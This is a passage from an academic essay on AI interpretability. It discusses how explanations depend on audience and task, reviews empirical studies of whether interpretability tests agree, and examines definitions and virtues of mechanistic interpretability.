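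Erasmus and colleagues accept that nobody can apply their framework without first choosing which features of an explanation provide understanding. They suspect that many calls for explainable medical AI are really calls for systems that clinicians, patients and perhaps the general public could all understand. Simplicity may be the only thing that helps such a mixed audience, but hospitals that insist on simplicity may end up with weaker systems. Erasmus and colleagues would rather keep the complex system and interpret it differently for different users, which requires some account of who the users are and what they need.

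#### Six roles

In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) distinguish six roles that people can have in relation to a machine-learning system:

- creators own or build it;
- operators give it inputs and receive its outputs;
- executors make decisions using those outputs;
- decision-subjects are the people whom the decisions affect;
- data-subjects are the people whose personal data trained it;
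- examiners audit or investigate it.

One person can have several roles, and it isn't always clear who has which. The researchers disagreed among themselves about who the executor is when a system advises on treatment, because the doctor is responsible for the decision but the patient ultimately makes it.

The roles include people whom developers might forget. A former patient whose records helped to train a system may want them deleted, and may want to know whether deletion would change the system. It would have an immediate effect on a system that compares each new patient with stored records, but a neural network wouldn't change until someone retrained it. An examiner investigating an old decision needs the explanation that the system would have given at the time, which could be expensive to provide if the system keeps learning.

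Some of these people want opposite things. In one scenario, an army uses a system to recognise targets, and the decision-subject is a person the army may shoot. That person would like to know how the system works in order to avoid being recognised. Making a system interpretable to someone is therefore not always good for everyone.

#### Four questions

Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, adopts these roles and asks what people in each role need to know. Following Humphreys, he treats opacity as a particular person's lack of knowledge about a system, so no system is opaque in itself. He then borrows four questions from the neuroscientist David Marr's account of how to explain the mind: what a system does, and why, how and where it does it.

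In a bank, a clerk who enters applications needs to know *what* the system does with its inputs, including whether to type the year first in a date of birth. A manager who sees a risk score of 0.794 must know what it means about the applicant. Zednik counts this as a *why* question because it connects the system's numbers with things in the world. Applicants and regulators also ask why questions, such as whether a foreign place of birth raised the score. He argues that making a system transparent to these people means examining its environment more than its internal workings.

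It is usually creators who ask *how* the program gets from input to output, and *where* in the hardware it does so. Zednik's example is a study by Hupkes and colleagues of networks that work out sums such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7), reading from left to right. A network that finished the inner bracket first would hold −1 after reading the 3. One that removed the brackets as it went, flipping signs where necessary, would hold 6. The researchers trained a second network to read off the value from the first one's activity, and the results fitted the sign-flipping method better. This answers a *how* question, but Zednik points out that it is unclear how anyone could use the answer to change the network's behaviour.

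Looking out and looking in can overlap. An applicant who asks why the bank refused her wants an answer about the world, such as her income or her postcode. But as with the two lending models, someone may have to look inside the model or design new tests to find the true answer. Zednik first assigns examiners why questions and later adds how questions, which seems right for an auditor who suspects that a company is hiding something.

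#### Three kinds of intelligibility

In *Different "Intelligibility" for Different Folks*, Zhou and Danks (2020) sort people by their goals, regardless of their jobs. They use "intelligibility" as a general term that covers interpretability and explainability.

Affectees, people who are affected by a system but don't use it, can change at most its inputs. They need to know how different inputs would have changed the output, but not how the system calculates it. For example, someone can know that a system computes *x*² − *y*² without knowing whether it squares both numbers and subtracts, or multiplies *x* + *y* by *x* − *y*. Users need to know what the system is for and under what conditions it works, and much of this may already be in the design documents. Only Engineers, who want to change the system, need to know the causal process inside it. An auditor who wants to inspect the internals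 would also count as an Engineer, because the category depends on a person's goal.

Zhou and Danks also warn that Affectees may learn what would change a system's output without learning what would change anything else. For example, removing a symptom from a patient's record might change the diagnosis, but relieving the symptom might not cure the disease. *Explainable AI in healthcare* makes the related criticism that many people in health care want causal explanations, which current methods often can't supply.

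### A schema with four places

All these accounts mention a person and something that the person wants to do. We can put them together in one schema:

*Explanation E makes model M interpretable to audience A for task T if A does T better with E than without it.*

Buchholz (2022), in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, lists four similar factors: what to explain, to whom, by what instrument and for what goal. He argues that what is explained, the audience and the goal determine which instruments are suitable.

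*A Formal Framework to Characterize Interpretability of Procedures* (Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues, 2017) gives an earlier, mathematical definition, based on a person's error rate at a task before and after receiving some information. If the rate is *e* without the information and at most δ × *e* with it, the source of the information is "δ-interpretable" for that person and task. A smaller δ is better. In the paper's example, an engineer at a chip factory saw a list of at most four rules drawn from production data, noticed a problem with some gas flows and fixed it. The share of silicon wafers that met the specification rose from 80% to 81%, so the failure rate fell from 20% to 19%, and δ was 19/20, or 0.95.

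Their definition is broader than the schema in two ways. The recipient of the information can be another computer program, and the information doesn't have to explain a model, as with the engineer's rules, which were about a factory. The schema needs the stricter condition that *E* explains *M*. Without it, any diagnostic program would count as interpretable if a colleague told the doctor the right diagnosis.

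#### One classifier and four askers

The breast-density network can illustrate the schema. All four people are asking about the same network, but the tasks, explanations and tests here are invented.

| Audience | Task | Explanation that might help | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Repair the network, which makes mistakes on images from a new scanner | An account of which neurons respond to the scanner's markings and how they affect the grade | Fewer errors on new images after the repair than if the developer had only a list of the mistakes |
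| Doctor | Accept or correct each grade | A map of the tissue that most influenced the grade | More final grades that match those of an expert panel |
| Patient | Decide whether to have an extra scan | A plain statement that the program estimates density from the image and doesn't look for tumours | More choices that fit the priorities patients stated beforehand |
| Auditor | Approve or reject the network | A summary of what drives the grades for different scanners and groups of patients | More correct verdicts on a set of networks, some with faults that the testers planted |

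The doctor's test shows why the measure has to concern the task. Suppose the network grades 1,000 mammograms and gets 850 right. Without an explanation, doctors correct 60 of the 150 mistakes but change 40 right grades to wrong ones, which leaves 870 right. With one kind of map, they correct 90 mistakes and spoil 30 right grades, which leaves 910 right. With a more reassuring map, they correct only 20 mistakes and spoil 5 right grades, which leaves 865 right. Doctors accept 97.5% of the network's grades with the reassuring map and 90% without a map, so a hospital that judged maps by acceptance would choose the reassuring one, even though doctors get fewer grades right with it than with no map at all.

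No expert panel can supply the right answer for the patient, because one woman may want every possible chance of finding a tumour early and another may dread false alarms. If either believes that "dense" means the program has seen something suspicious, the plain statement could change her mind about the scan. The developer already knows what that statement says, and the developer's account of neurons would not help the patient.

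The idea of matching explanations to users and tasks has become common. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* recommends analysis of individual training examples for developers and summaries of the whole system for auditors. The trade report *Closing the Trust Gap in Medical Imaging AI* describes a 2026 framework that requires explanations to suit both the user and the clinical task. The schema adds a comparison, because an explanation can fully suit a doctor's job without improving how well the doctor does it.

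### One concept or a common form of words

Zhou and Danks reject the idea that there is one notion of intelligibility with a few blanks to fill in, such as the person's background knowledge. They think people's goals differ so much that they require different notions. Their argument doesn't quite establish this. A patient and an engineer do need different kinds of information, but the schema allows for that by letting *E* vary. Zhou and Danks also describe intelligibility in general as a property that advances people's interests and their ability to reach their goals, which is already one relation with blanks to fill in.

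"Poisonous" is a relation of this kind. A dose of chocolate that wouldn't harm a person can poison a dog, and arsenic and carbon monoxide cause harm in different ways, but people don't usually conclude that there are several concepts of poison. If interpretability is like this, all four askers want the same thing in different circumstances.

The comparison is imperfect because poisons have similar results, illness or death, whereas "better" in the schema means fewer faulty grades for the doctor and a more fitting choice for the patient, and nobody can add the two together. "Useful" may be a closer comparison. It is a sound concept that applies to both maps and saucepans, but nobody would try to measure progress in making objects useful in general. Treating interpretability as one concept therefore gives only a partial ranking, even after someone fills in the blanks. Dhurandhar and colleagues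 can rank sources of information for a given recipient and set of cases, but their definition provides no way to compare a gain for doctors with a gain for auditors.

Treating interpretability as several concepts also has drawbacks. Someone must decide how many concepts there are, and the number of goals isn't fixed. Zhou and Danks admit that their list of three may be incomplete and that Users might need dividing further. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses only two, calling explanation for ordinary people "explainability" and explanation for theorists "interpretability" in a narrower sense. The doctor and the auditor don't fit easily into either category. Separate concepts also make it harder to see why one discovery can help several audiences. If the developer finds that the network reads the scanner's markings, the auditor and the doctor will also want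 to know.

*Explanatory pragmatism*, a paper on medical AI, warns that researchers from different fields may misunderstand one another because they have no overarching definition of explainability. A shared schema would reduce that risk, since two researchers who filled it in differently could see where they differed. It seems best to define interpretability with one relation and measure it with separate tests. Experiments are needed to show whether those tests tend to give the same answer.

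### What the schema leaves out

Some people want to understand a network without wanting to do anything with it. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* cites David Bau's defence of curiosity-driven research, which is that nobody yet knows which techniques will turn out to be useful. This fits the schema reasonably well because it only postpones the task. The schema fits less well for a scientist who would want to know how networks represent grammar even if the knowledge never helped anyone. *See What I Mean?* (2025), a model of how people understand explanations, accordingly separates people's goals for an explanation from their goals for a task.

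The task could be understanding itself, but then we have to define what counts as doing better at it. Páez's measure, the ability to say what a system would do in other circumstances, would often be fair. Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest that when people don't intend to act, an explanation might be judged by their satisfaction or their confidence in the model. This is a bad measure because a false explanation can be very satisfying.

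The schema doesn't require *E* to be true, unless something must be true to count as an explanation. Zhou and Danks accept this, and argue that a slightly false account can help someone more than an accurate one if the false parts concern situations the person never meets, as is often the case with simplifications. They still recommend true information as the normal starting point. That is sensible for the doctor, who may one day meet the situation that the simplification left out.

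*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour can pass strict tests, both predicting the behaviour and matching the network's internal states. Any of these explanations will do for someone who cares only about the task, but someone who wants to know what the network is really doing has to choose between them, and the schema provides no way to do so.

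It also matters who picks the task, because a developer could satisfy the schema with a task so easy that almost any explanation would help. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that judging explanations by their practical results can become an excuse for vagueness if researchers claim success on easy tasks and avoid harder questions. To prevent this, researchers would have to name the task before seeing the results and explain why they think it matters to the audience.

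Finally, people sometimes feel entitled to an explanation whether or not it helps them do anything better. *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2023) discusses the view that AI used for high-stakes decisions must be explainable to be legitimate. On that view, a hospital could wrong a patient by giving her no explanation, even if she would have made the same choice with one. Zhou and Danks mention such moral requirements but hold that intelligibility has no value apart from people's goals and interests. They could reply that being treated with respect is one of the patient's interests. This is plausible, but it requires a very broad idea of a task, because the explanation doesn't help her do anything better.

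Zednik suggests that when the person can't follow any adequate explanation, society may have to rely on expert witnesses, as courts already do with difficult science. In terms of the schema, the system would be interpretable to the expert but not to the patient, whose protection would depend on the expert's competence and honesty.

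## Whether tests of interpretability agree with one another

A doctor, a patient and an auditor may each need a different test of whether an explanation helps, but the same explanations could still do well on all the tests. In roughly the same way, people who can lift heavy weights can usually push and pull hard too, so it makes sense to call someone strong without naming an exercise. Researchers can reasonably treat interpretability as one property if explanations that help doctors also tend to help auditors, but a single score will mislead some people if the best explanation for doctors is often among the worst for auditors.

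Psychologists have the same problem with traits they can't observe directly. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes two kinds of evidence that a test measures the right thing. Convergent evidence is agreement with tests of related things, and discriminant evidence is a lack of agreement with tests of unrelated things. Both are necessary, because a questionnaire that agrees with every other questionnaire may be measuring only people's mood.

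### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, distinguishes three levels at which researchers can test an explanation.

- In *application-grounded* evaluation, experts do the real task, such as diagnosing patients. Doshi-Velez and Kim want researchers to compare the results with how well explanations written by people help others do the same task.
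- In *human-grounded* evaluation, people who needn't be experts do a simplified task. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output (forward simulation), or say what would have to change to produce a different output.
- *Functionally grounded* evaluation involves no people. A formula stands in for them, for example by counting how many inputs an explanation mentions.

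Evaluating explanations with formulas is much cheaper than testing them with doctors, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, found over 400 such formulas in 362 sources. Using them assumes that an explanation with a better score will also help people more in practice. Doshi-Velez and Kim say that this should be so, but they treat finding the right formulas as an open problem. They think formulas are most appropriate after experiments with people have validated the type of model or measure in question.

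They also propose a way to study the links. Researchers would draw up a large table with real tasks as rows and explanation methods as columns, and record in each cell how well people did on that task with that method. A program would then look for a few hidden factors that account for the results.

The number of factors that determine a method's benefit for a task matters for whether interpretability is one property. If there is only one factor, the benefit is *a* × *b*, where *b* is how interpretable the method makes a model and *a* is how much the task depends on interpretability. Suppose three methods have *b* values of 1, 2 and 3. Their benefits are 2, 4 and 6 for a task with an *a* of 2, and 5, 10 and 15 for a task with an *a* of 5. The methods rank in the same order for every task with a positive *a*. If there is a second factor, such as how quickly people can read an explanation,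 the order can reverse for a nurse in a hurry.

### Four experiments on apartment prices

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) made an early attempt to look for such reversals, and it remains one of the largest. Their paper, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, describes interpretability as a "latent property" that nobody can measure directly but that affects what people can do. In four preregistered experiments, 3,800 members of the public estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a model.

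The model was a linear regression with either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some participants saw its weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom, and others saw a black box. With one exception, the researchers chose apartments for which the two-input and eight-input versions gave the same rounded prediction, so differences in behaviour came almost entirely from how they presented the model.

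In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments and then saw twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments were unusual. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model overpriced this apartment because it added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms.

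The second experiment repeated the first with prices typical of the whole United States. In the third, participants estimated every price before they heard about the model, so that the researchers could measure how far each person moved towards its predictions. Someone who first estimates $900,000, sees the model's prediction of $1.1 million and settles on $1 million has moved halfway, which is a "weight of advice" of 0.5. In the fourth, half the participants saw a warning that an apartment was unusual.

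| Experiment | Predicting the model's output | Following its advice on ordinary apartments | Noticing its mistake on the three-bathroom apartment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1,250 people) | Best with two visible inputs | No significant difference | Worse with visible weights |
| 2 (750 people) | Best with two visible inputs | No significant difference | Worse with visible weights |
| 3 (1,000 people) | Not tested | No significant difference | No significant difference |
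| 4 (800 people) | Not tested | Not reported | Worse with visible weights, unless people saw the warning |

The column on advice compares the two most different presentations, the visible two-input model and the eight-input black box. On ordinary apartments, participants would have done better to copy the model's predictions than to adjust them. In the first experiment, participants were slightly more confident in the visible model than in the black box, but they followed it no more closely. The difference in confidence disappeared in the second experiment.

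Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the visible weights distracted people from the unusual number of bathrooms. The warning in the fourth experiment removed the disadvantage of seeing the weights, which supports this explanation. In the first two experiments, people may also have stuck too closely to their own guesses of what the model would predict. Those who could see the weights guessed its inflated prices more accurately, which may have made them worse at correcting its errors.

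Visible weights helped people predict the small model's output, but not the larger one's. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight of the larger model's weights predicted its output worse than any other group, including those with a black box.

These results come from laypeople and one simple model, so they are little evidence of how an engineer would use an explanation of a neural network. The lack of a difference in following advice is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the first experiment was planned to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of $50,000 and could easily have missed a smaller one. The reversal between predicting the model and noticing its mistake is the stronger result because it appeared in two experiments.

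### When explanations of one prediction conflict

People can also check one explanation against another. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

The interviews led to six measures of agreement. Suppose a borrower is refused a loan, and one method lists the most important inputs as income, debts and age, while another lists debts, income and postcode. Both methods show that her debts counted against her, but only one shows that her income did.

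- *Feature agreement* is the share of top inputs that appear on both lists, here 2/3.
- *Rank agreement* also requires the same position on each list, so it is 0.
- *Sign agreement* requires the same direction of effect but not the same position. Only debts qualify, so it is 1/3.
- *Signed rank agreement* requires the same position and the same direction, and is 0.
- *Rank correlation* compares the order of any chosen inputs, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse.
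- *Pairwise rank agreement* is the share of pairs of chosen inputs that both methods put in the same order.

Krishna and colleagues applied six explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, to models of tabular data, news text and photographs. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data about reoffending, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants. For news text, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. For photographs, LIME and SHAP, which scored whole regions of an image, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while two methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

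Some of these conflicts arise because the methods measure different things. Two of the six methods that regularly disagreed were the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if an input changed slightly, and the gradient multiplied by the input. Suppose a credit score is 3 × income + 1 × savings, and an applicant has an income of 0.5 and savings of 4, in suitable units. The gradients are 3 and 1, so income ranks first. Multiplying by the inputs gives 1.5 and 4, so savings rank first. Both rankings are correct. A small rise in income would improve her score more than an equal rise in savings, but more of her present score comes from savings.

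*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many disagreements to mathematical choices that users rarely see. One such choice is what to substitute for an input when measuring how much it matters, since a model usually can't run with the input missing. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) points out that changing such a setting can make a single method produce conflicting explanations.

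*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) holds predictions constant and finds that different types of model can still get different explanations. Sometimes the explanations should differ, as with the bank's income model and postcode model. Both refused exactly the same people, but a method that gave them the same explanation would be wrong about at least one of the models.

Two methods can agree and still be wrong, because they can make the same mistake. Developers can also produce agreement deliberately. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes training models so that different methods give more similar explanations of them. Users may then get more consistent explanations, but that doesn't show the explanations are accurate.

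People had few good ways to choose between conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues showed such explanations to 25 researchers and data scientists. About a third of the reasons they gave for preferring one explanation concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that the explanation matched their intuition better. Intuition is a poor guide for discovering that a model has learned something strange, such as that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five described no way to resolve them, and two used a measure such as faithfulness to the model.

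### What later studies found

Measures of faithfulness, which are supposed to show how well an explanation reflects what a model does, also conflict. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) ranked 17 explanation methods on 11 such measures, and one method came second on one measure and sixteenth on another.

Whether faithfulness helps people is a separate question. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* with 200 people and a simulated AI that sorted curves into two classes. The class depended on whether a curve had a peak or a valley at one place, which a heat map highlighted. The researchers shifted the map so that it covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the stretch that decided the class. After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 more.

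Participants were right 69% of the time with the accurate map, 62% at 85% coverage, 54% at 70% and 53% at 55%, where guessing would give 50%. This is some support for the assumption that formula scores reflect how well a method works for people, since a large loss of correctness did make participants worse at predicting. But the results were inconclusive on whether going from 100% to 85% made a difference, and going from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference. Raising a method's score by a few points may therefore not help its users.

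Baer and colleagues also asked participants to describe the AI's rule. With the accurate map, 23 of 51 people predicted at least 80% of the answers correctly, but only 12 of those 23 could name the rule. Nine named a wrong one and two named none. Some of these 11 may have understood the rule but been unable to put it into words. Others may have learned a trick that worked on these curves but would fail on different ones.

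Results from more realistic work are less encouraging. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. The researchers compared eight versions of Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs by averaging how much each input changes the prediction when it is added to different sets of the others. The versions differ in what they substitute for an absent input, and all were displayed in the same way.

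The version that replaced absent inputs with zeros did best on one standard test of faithfulness, which removes inputs in order of importance and measures how quickly the model's confidence falls. It did worst on clarity, with odds of a "clear" rating 43% below average. People also found the version that concentrated on the fewest inputs confusing, although researchers often assume that using fewer inputs makes an explanation easier to understand. No version reliably improved the accuracy of the analysts' decisions, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit. Three versions raised the odds of higher confidence among the analysts by about half compared with no explanation. A bank that chose between versions by their formal scores could easily pick one that its analysts found confusing.

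When people rate explanations on several qualities, their ratings of those qualities agree closely. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, asked 167 people to rate 85 explanations for accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and overall satisfaction. A single factor accounted for 74% of the variation in the ratings. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), six questionnaire measures of explanation quality overlapped so much that they failed the usual checks that they measure different things.

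The common factor may just be how much people liked the explanation, rather than interpretability as a single property. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, ratings correlated with one another at 0.65 to 0.83, but no rating correlated above 0.24 with success at predicting the AI. With the two least accurate maps, nearly 40% of participants said they understood how the AI worked, although as a group they did little better than guessing. Some ratings are more closely related to performance than others. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) found that people who thought explanations had more explanatory power made fewer errors (a modest correlation of −0.32), but satisfaction with the system had almost no relation to errors.

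Liedeker and colleagues also compared the ratings with seven automatic measures and found only one significant correlation overall, of 0.31. Explanations that changed a more varied set of inputs got worse ratings when they were about mushrooms but better ones when they were about obesity. With at most 30 explanations per subject, the study could reliably detect only strong correlations, but an automatic measure would need a strong correlation with people's ratings to replace them.

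### Different aims or bad tests

Noise is one of several possible causes of divergent results. The expected correlation between two tests is the true correlation multiplied by √(*r*₁ × *r*₂), where *r*₁ and *r*₂ measure how consistently each test gives the same result when repeated. If both are 0.5, two tests of exactly the same thing will have a correlation of only 0.5. This may explain some of the weak correlations.

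The apartment results are unlikely to be noise, because visible weights made people significantly better at one task and significantly worse at another, catching mistakes. A display that distracts people from the case in front of them is worse for catching mistakes. A warning was enough to remove this disadvantage, so someone who thinks interpretability is one property could blame the test, but doctors won't always have a warning. The reversal is therefore evidence against a single scale of interpretability, though interpretability could still be a single concept if that concept is a relation that includes the task.

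For most of the other results, it is hard to tell whether the aims differ or the tests are bad, because few studies measure one aim in two good ways. Baer and colleagues came close to doing this when they asked people both to predict what the AI would do and to describe its rule. The two measures often gave different results, which might mean that predicting and describing are separate abilities or that short written answers are a bad test.

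A better study would include at least two tests of every aim. The possible results would then look different:

| Situation | Two tests of the same aim | Tests of different aims |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability is one property and the tests are good | Agree | Agree |
| The aims differ and the tests are good | Agree | Often disagree |
| The tests are bad | Disagree | Disagree |

Researchers could build a lending model with known rules and planted faults. They would write 40 explanations of it that varied in length, format and accuracy, including a few that were false or empty. People might use the explanations to predict the model's decisions, catch its mistakes and find out what would reverse a refusal. Each of these aims would have one multiple-choice test and one with written answers. If the multiple-choice tests agreed with each other but not with the written tests, the test format would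 explain the disagreement.

Each participant would see one explanation and take one test, so that no test could influence another. In the apartment experiments, guessing the model's predicted price may have had such an influence. With 30 people for every combination of explanation and test, the study would need 7,200 participants, nearly twice as many as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recruited. Using fewer explanations would save money but make the estimated correlation too imprecise. With 12 explanations, an observed correlation of 0.7 would be compatible with a true correlation from about 0.2 to 0.9, while with 40 the range would be about 0.5 to 0.8.

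Bad tests could agree with one another if they shared a flaw, so researchers should also check each test using false and empty explanations. For example, a test of whether explanations help people catch mistakes should give a higher score to an explanation that points to a planted fault than to an empty one. Researchers should discard any test that doesn't.

In the last stage, expert loan officers would work through past applications using the explanations that had done best and worst on the simplified tests, and the researchers would compare their decisions with what the borrowers later did. If the officers did no better with the explanations that had done best, the simplified tests could measure what they tested consistently and accurately but still not help a bank choose an explanation.

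## Whether mechanistic interpretability has a single aim

Tests of explanations give different results partly because doctors, loan officers and members of the public use explanations for different purposes. Mechanistic interpretability might avoid this problem. Its explanations are mostly for researchers, who all seem to want a causal account of what happens inside a network. If they do share that aim, they could agree on what counts as progress in their own field, even if no such agreement is possible for interpretability in general.

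### Four conditions

Ayonrinde and Jaburi try to define the field. They count an explanation as mechanistic interpretability only if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A *model-level* explanation is about the neural network alone. A chatbot, for example, also includes software that picks words using the network's probabilities, and perhaps search tools or other models. An explanation of why the network gave "Paris" a probability of 90% is model-level, but an explanation of why the chatbot answered "Lyon" is not if the reason is that the software happened to pick an unlikely word.

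An *ontic* explanation refers to real things. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's example is that a cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten atoms. The claim that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle into it is not ontic, because there is no aether.

A *causal-mechanistic* explanation goes step by step from cause to effect without gaps. For example, a metal rod expands when heated because its atoms vibrate more and move further apart. The law that all metals expand when heated doesn't qualify, because it gives no mechanism. The tungsten explanation doesn't qualify either, nor do correlations or statements of purpose, such as "the heart exists to pump blood."

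A *falsifiable* explanation makes predictions that could turn out wrong. "This neuron detects curves, so it will respond to an artificial curve of any colour" is falsifiable, but "This neuron has something to do with shape" is not, because hardly any result would count against it.

None of the conditions mentions understanding. A full record of every multiplication in a network, which could take a person 57 years to work through, seems to meet all four. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that such a record is always available but say it is usually a bad explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating. Their definition therefore sets a minimum, and they need something else to tell good explanations from bad ones.

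### How researchers use the word

In practice, "mechanistic" has a looser meaning. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four uses of "mechanistic interpretability":

- research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network;
- any research that describes a network's internals;
- the work of a particular community, many of whose members came to the subject because they feared that AI could be catastrophic;
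- all research on interpretability, especially of language models.

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his work on image classifiers from saliency maps, then the dominant method, and first used it publicly in 2020. When he and his colleagues turned to language models, other researchers had already been studying the internals of those models for years and had held a popular workshop since 2018. From then on, the difference between the two groups was more social than technical. For example, one guide to the field counted a technique as mechanistic but not the paper it credited for that technique. Many of the older group have since adopted the label, and Saphra and Wiegreffe mention students and grants among its attractions.

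Saphra and Wiegreffe also describe an even stricter technical sense, which requires a complete causal path from input to output. Suppose a model reads "ABABA" and predicts "B". Researchers have found parts called induction heads that look for an earlier "A" and attend to whatever followed it. On the strict definition, this is only part of an explanation, because it doesn't cover how the model recognises the repeating pattern or how it gets from attending to "B" to predicting it. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that this standard excludes most of the field's early work. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also forbid unexplained gaps, so their definition, taken literally, would exclude induction heads, one of the field's best-known discoveries. Their definition is therefore more useful as an ideal than as a test of which work counts as mechanistic interpretability.

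Ayonrinde and Jaburi know that their proposed usage is neater than the field's actual usage. They say the field settled on explaining models rather than whole systems by historical accident, and they don't claim that mechanistic research is better than other kinds. Their proposal has not settled the question, since *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) reports that the field still has no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description.

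Researchers who agreed on a definition could still have different aims. Sharkey and colleagues discuss practical uses including monitoring AI systems for unsafe reasoning, controlling their behaviour, predicting what they will do in new situations, improving how developers train and run them, and learning from what they know. These uses need different explanations. To stop a model from giving a certain answer, an engineer needs only one place where an intervention works. To certify that a lending model never uses applicants' postcodes, an auditor must rule out every way a postcode could affect the score. A biologist studying a protein model may care what its components represent but not where they are.

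### The interpreter's concepts and purposes

Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation is "interpreter-relative", meaning that it depends on the concepts people start with and on what they want to do. Someone who wants to make crude changes to a model can manage with a rougher account than someone who has to guarantee its performance. Even a method that seems to rely only on the data brings in assumptions. Anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder, for example, assumes that the network represents concepts in a simple additive way and uses only a few at a time.

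This position shares much with the view that interpretability is relative to an audience and a task. But on that view, a false explanation could count as a success if it helped someone. Ayonrinde and Jaburi let the audience choose only among explanations that meet the four conditions, and they want the chosen one to be *explanatorily faithful*, meaning it matches the network's activity at each layer as well as its output.

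The audience also matters when judging how well an explanation matches the network. Suppose two explanations predict a neuron's activity on 100 inputs. One is off by 1 on 99 of them and by 50 on the last. The other is off by 5 every time. The first has the smaller average error (1.49 against 5), and the second has the smaller worst error (5 against 50). An engineer who wants a rough picture would call the first more faithful, while a safety inspector might well choose the second. Ayonrinde and Jaburi seem to accept this, since they write that people can interpret a network only at some level of precision and by some measure of precision. So the audience helps decide which account is closer to what is happening inside the network, though it doesn't decide what is happening there.

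The whole project also relies on the conjecture that people can understand most of what matters to a network's behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't try to prove it. They have in mind people with plenty of time, good explanations and aids to memory, none of which a radiologist has between patients.

### Virtues that conflict

To compare explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, collect a list of virtues from the philosophy of science. They regard these as signs that an explanation is true, and define most of them mathematically. For an explanation *E*:

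- *accuracy* is *P*(*x*ₜ | *E*), the probability that *E* gives to the observations *x*ₜ it was built to explain;
- *fruitfulness* is *P*(*x*ᵢ | *E*), the same for observations *x*ᵢ that nobody had when they built it;
- *conciseness* is |*E*|ᴮ, the number of bits needed to write *E* down for someone who already has the background theory *B*, and lower is better.

The formula accounts for the reader through *B*. The network that learned to do clock arithmetic using a Fourier transform has a short explanation for a mathematician, but anyone else would also need a definition of the transform.

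Another virtue, being *hard to vary*, combines accuracy with simplicity. An explanation has this virtue if no small change to it would raise log *P*(*x*ₜ | *E*) − *k*(*E*), where *k* measures complexity. Suppose an explanation predicts whether a neuron will respond and gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 each time, and adding an exception that takes 20 bits to write raises this to 0.95. Over 100 inputs, the exception improves accuracy by 100 × log₂(0.95/0.9), or about 8 bits, which is less than the 20 bits it adds, so it should be left out. Over 1,000 inputs the gain is about 78 bits, so the exception should stay.

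Two versions of the same virtue, such as simplicity, can conflict, just as different virtues can. Researchers usually judge the simplicity of a sparse autoencoder's output by how few components are active at once, which is a way of counting entities. If one autoencoder has 1,024 components, with ten active at a time, and another has about a million (2²⁰), with eight active, the second is simpler by this measure. But specifying each active component takes 10 bits in the first and 20 bits in the second. If recording how active each one is takes another 8 bits, the first description is 10 × 18 = 180 bits long and the second is 8 × 28 = 224 bits, so the first is simpler by description length.

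Larger autoencoders tend to split one broad component into many narrow ones, and researchers can't tell from the number of active components when to stop enlarging the autoencoder. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that measuring description length instead avoids unwanted splitting and gives researchers a principled way to choose the autoencoder's size.

They rank simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary as the most important virtues, but they have no general rule for trading one virtue against another. In their assessment of current methods, sparse autoencoders only partly meet the causal-mechanistic condition, which they treat as essential. The method they rate best, *compact proofs*, turns an explanation into a proof that the model gets at least a certain share of answers right. A good explanation gives a tight guarantee with a short proof. Running the model on every input would give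 the exact share but the longest proof. Nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees this way for much larger models.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

The framework is partly a response to a conflict between two explanations. Chughtai et al. and Stander et al. each proposed a plausible mechanism for how the same model does the same algorithmic task, but the two mechanisms are inconsistent.

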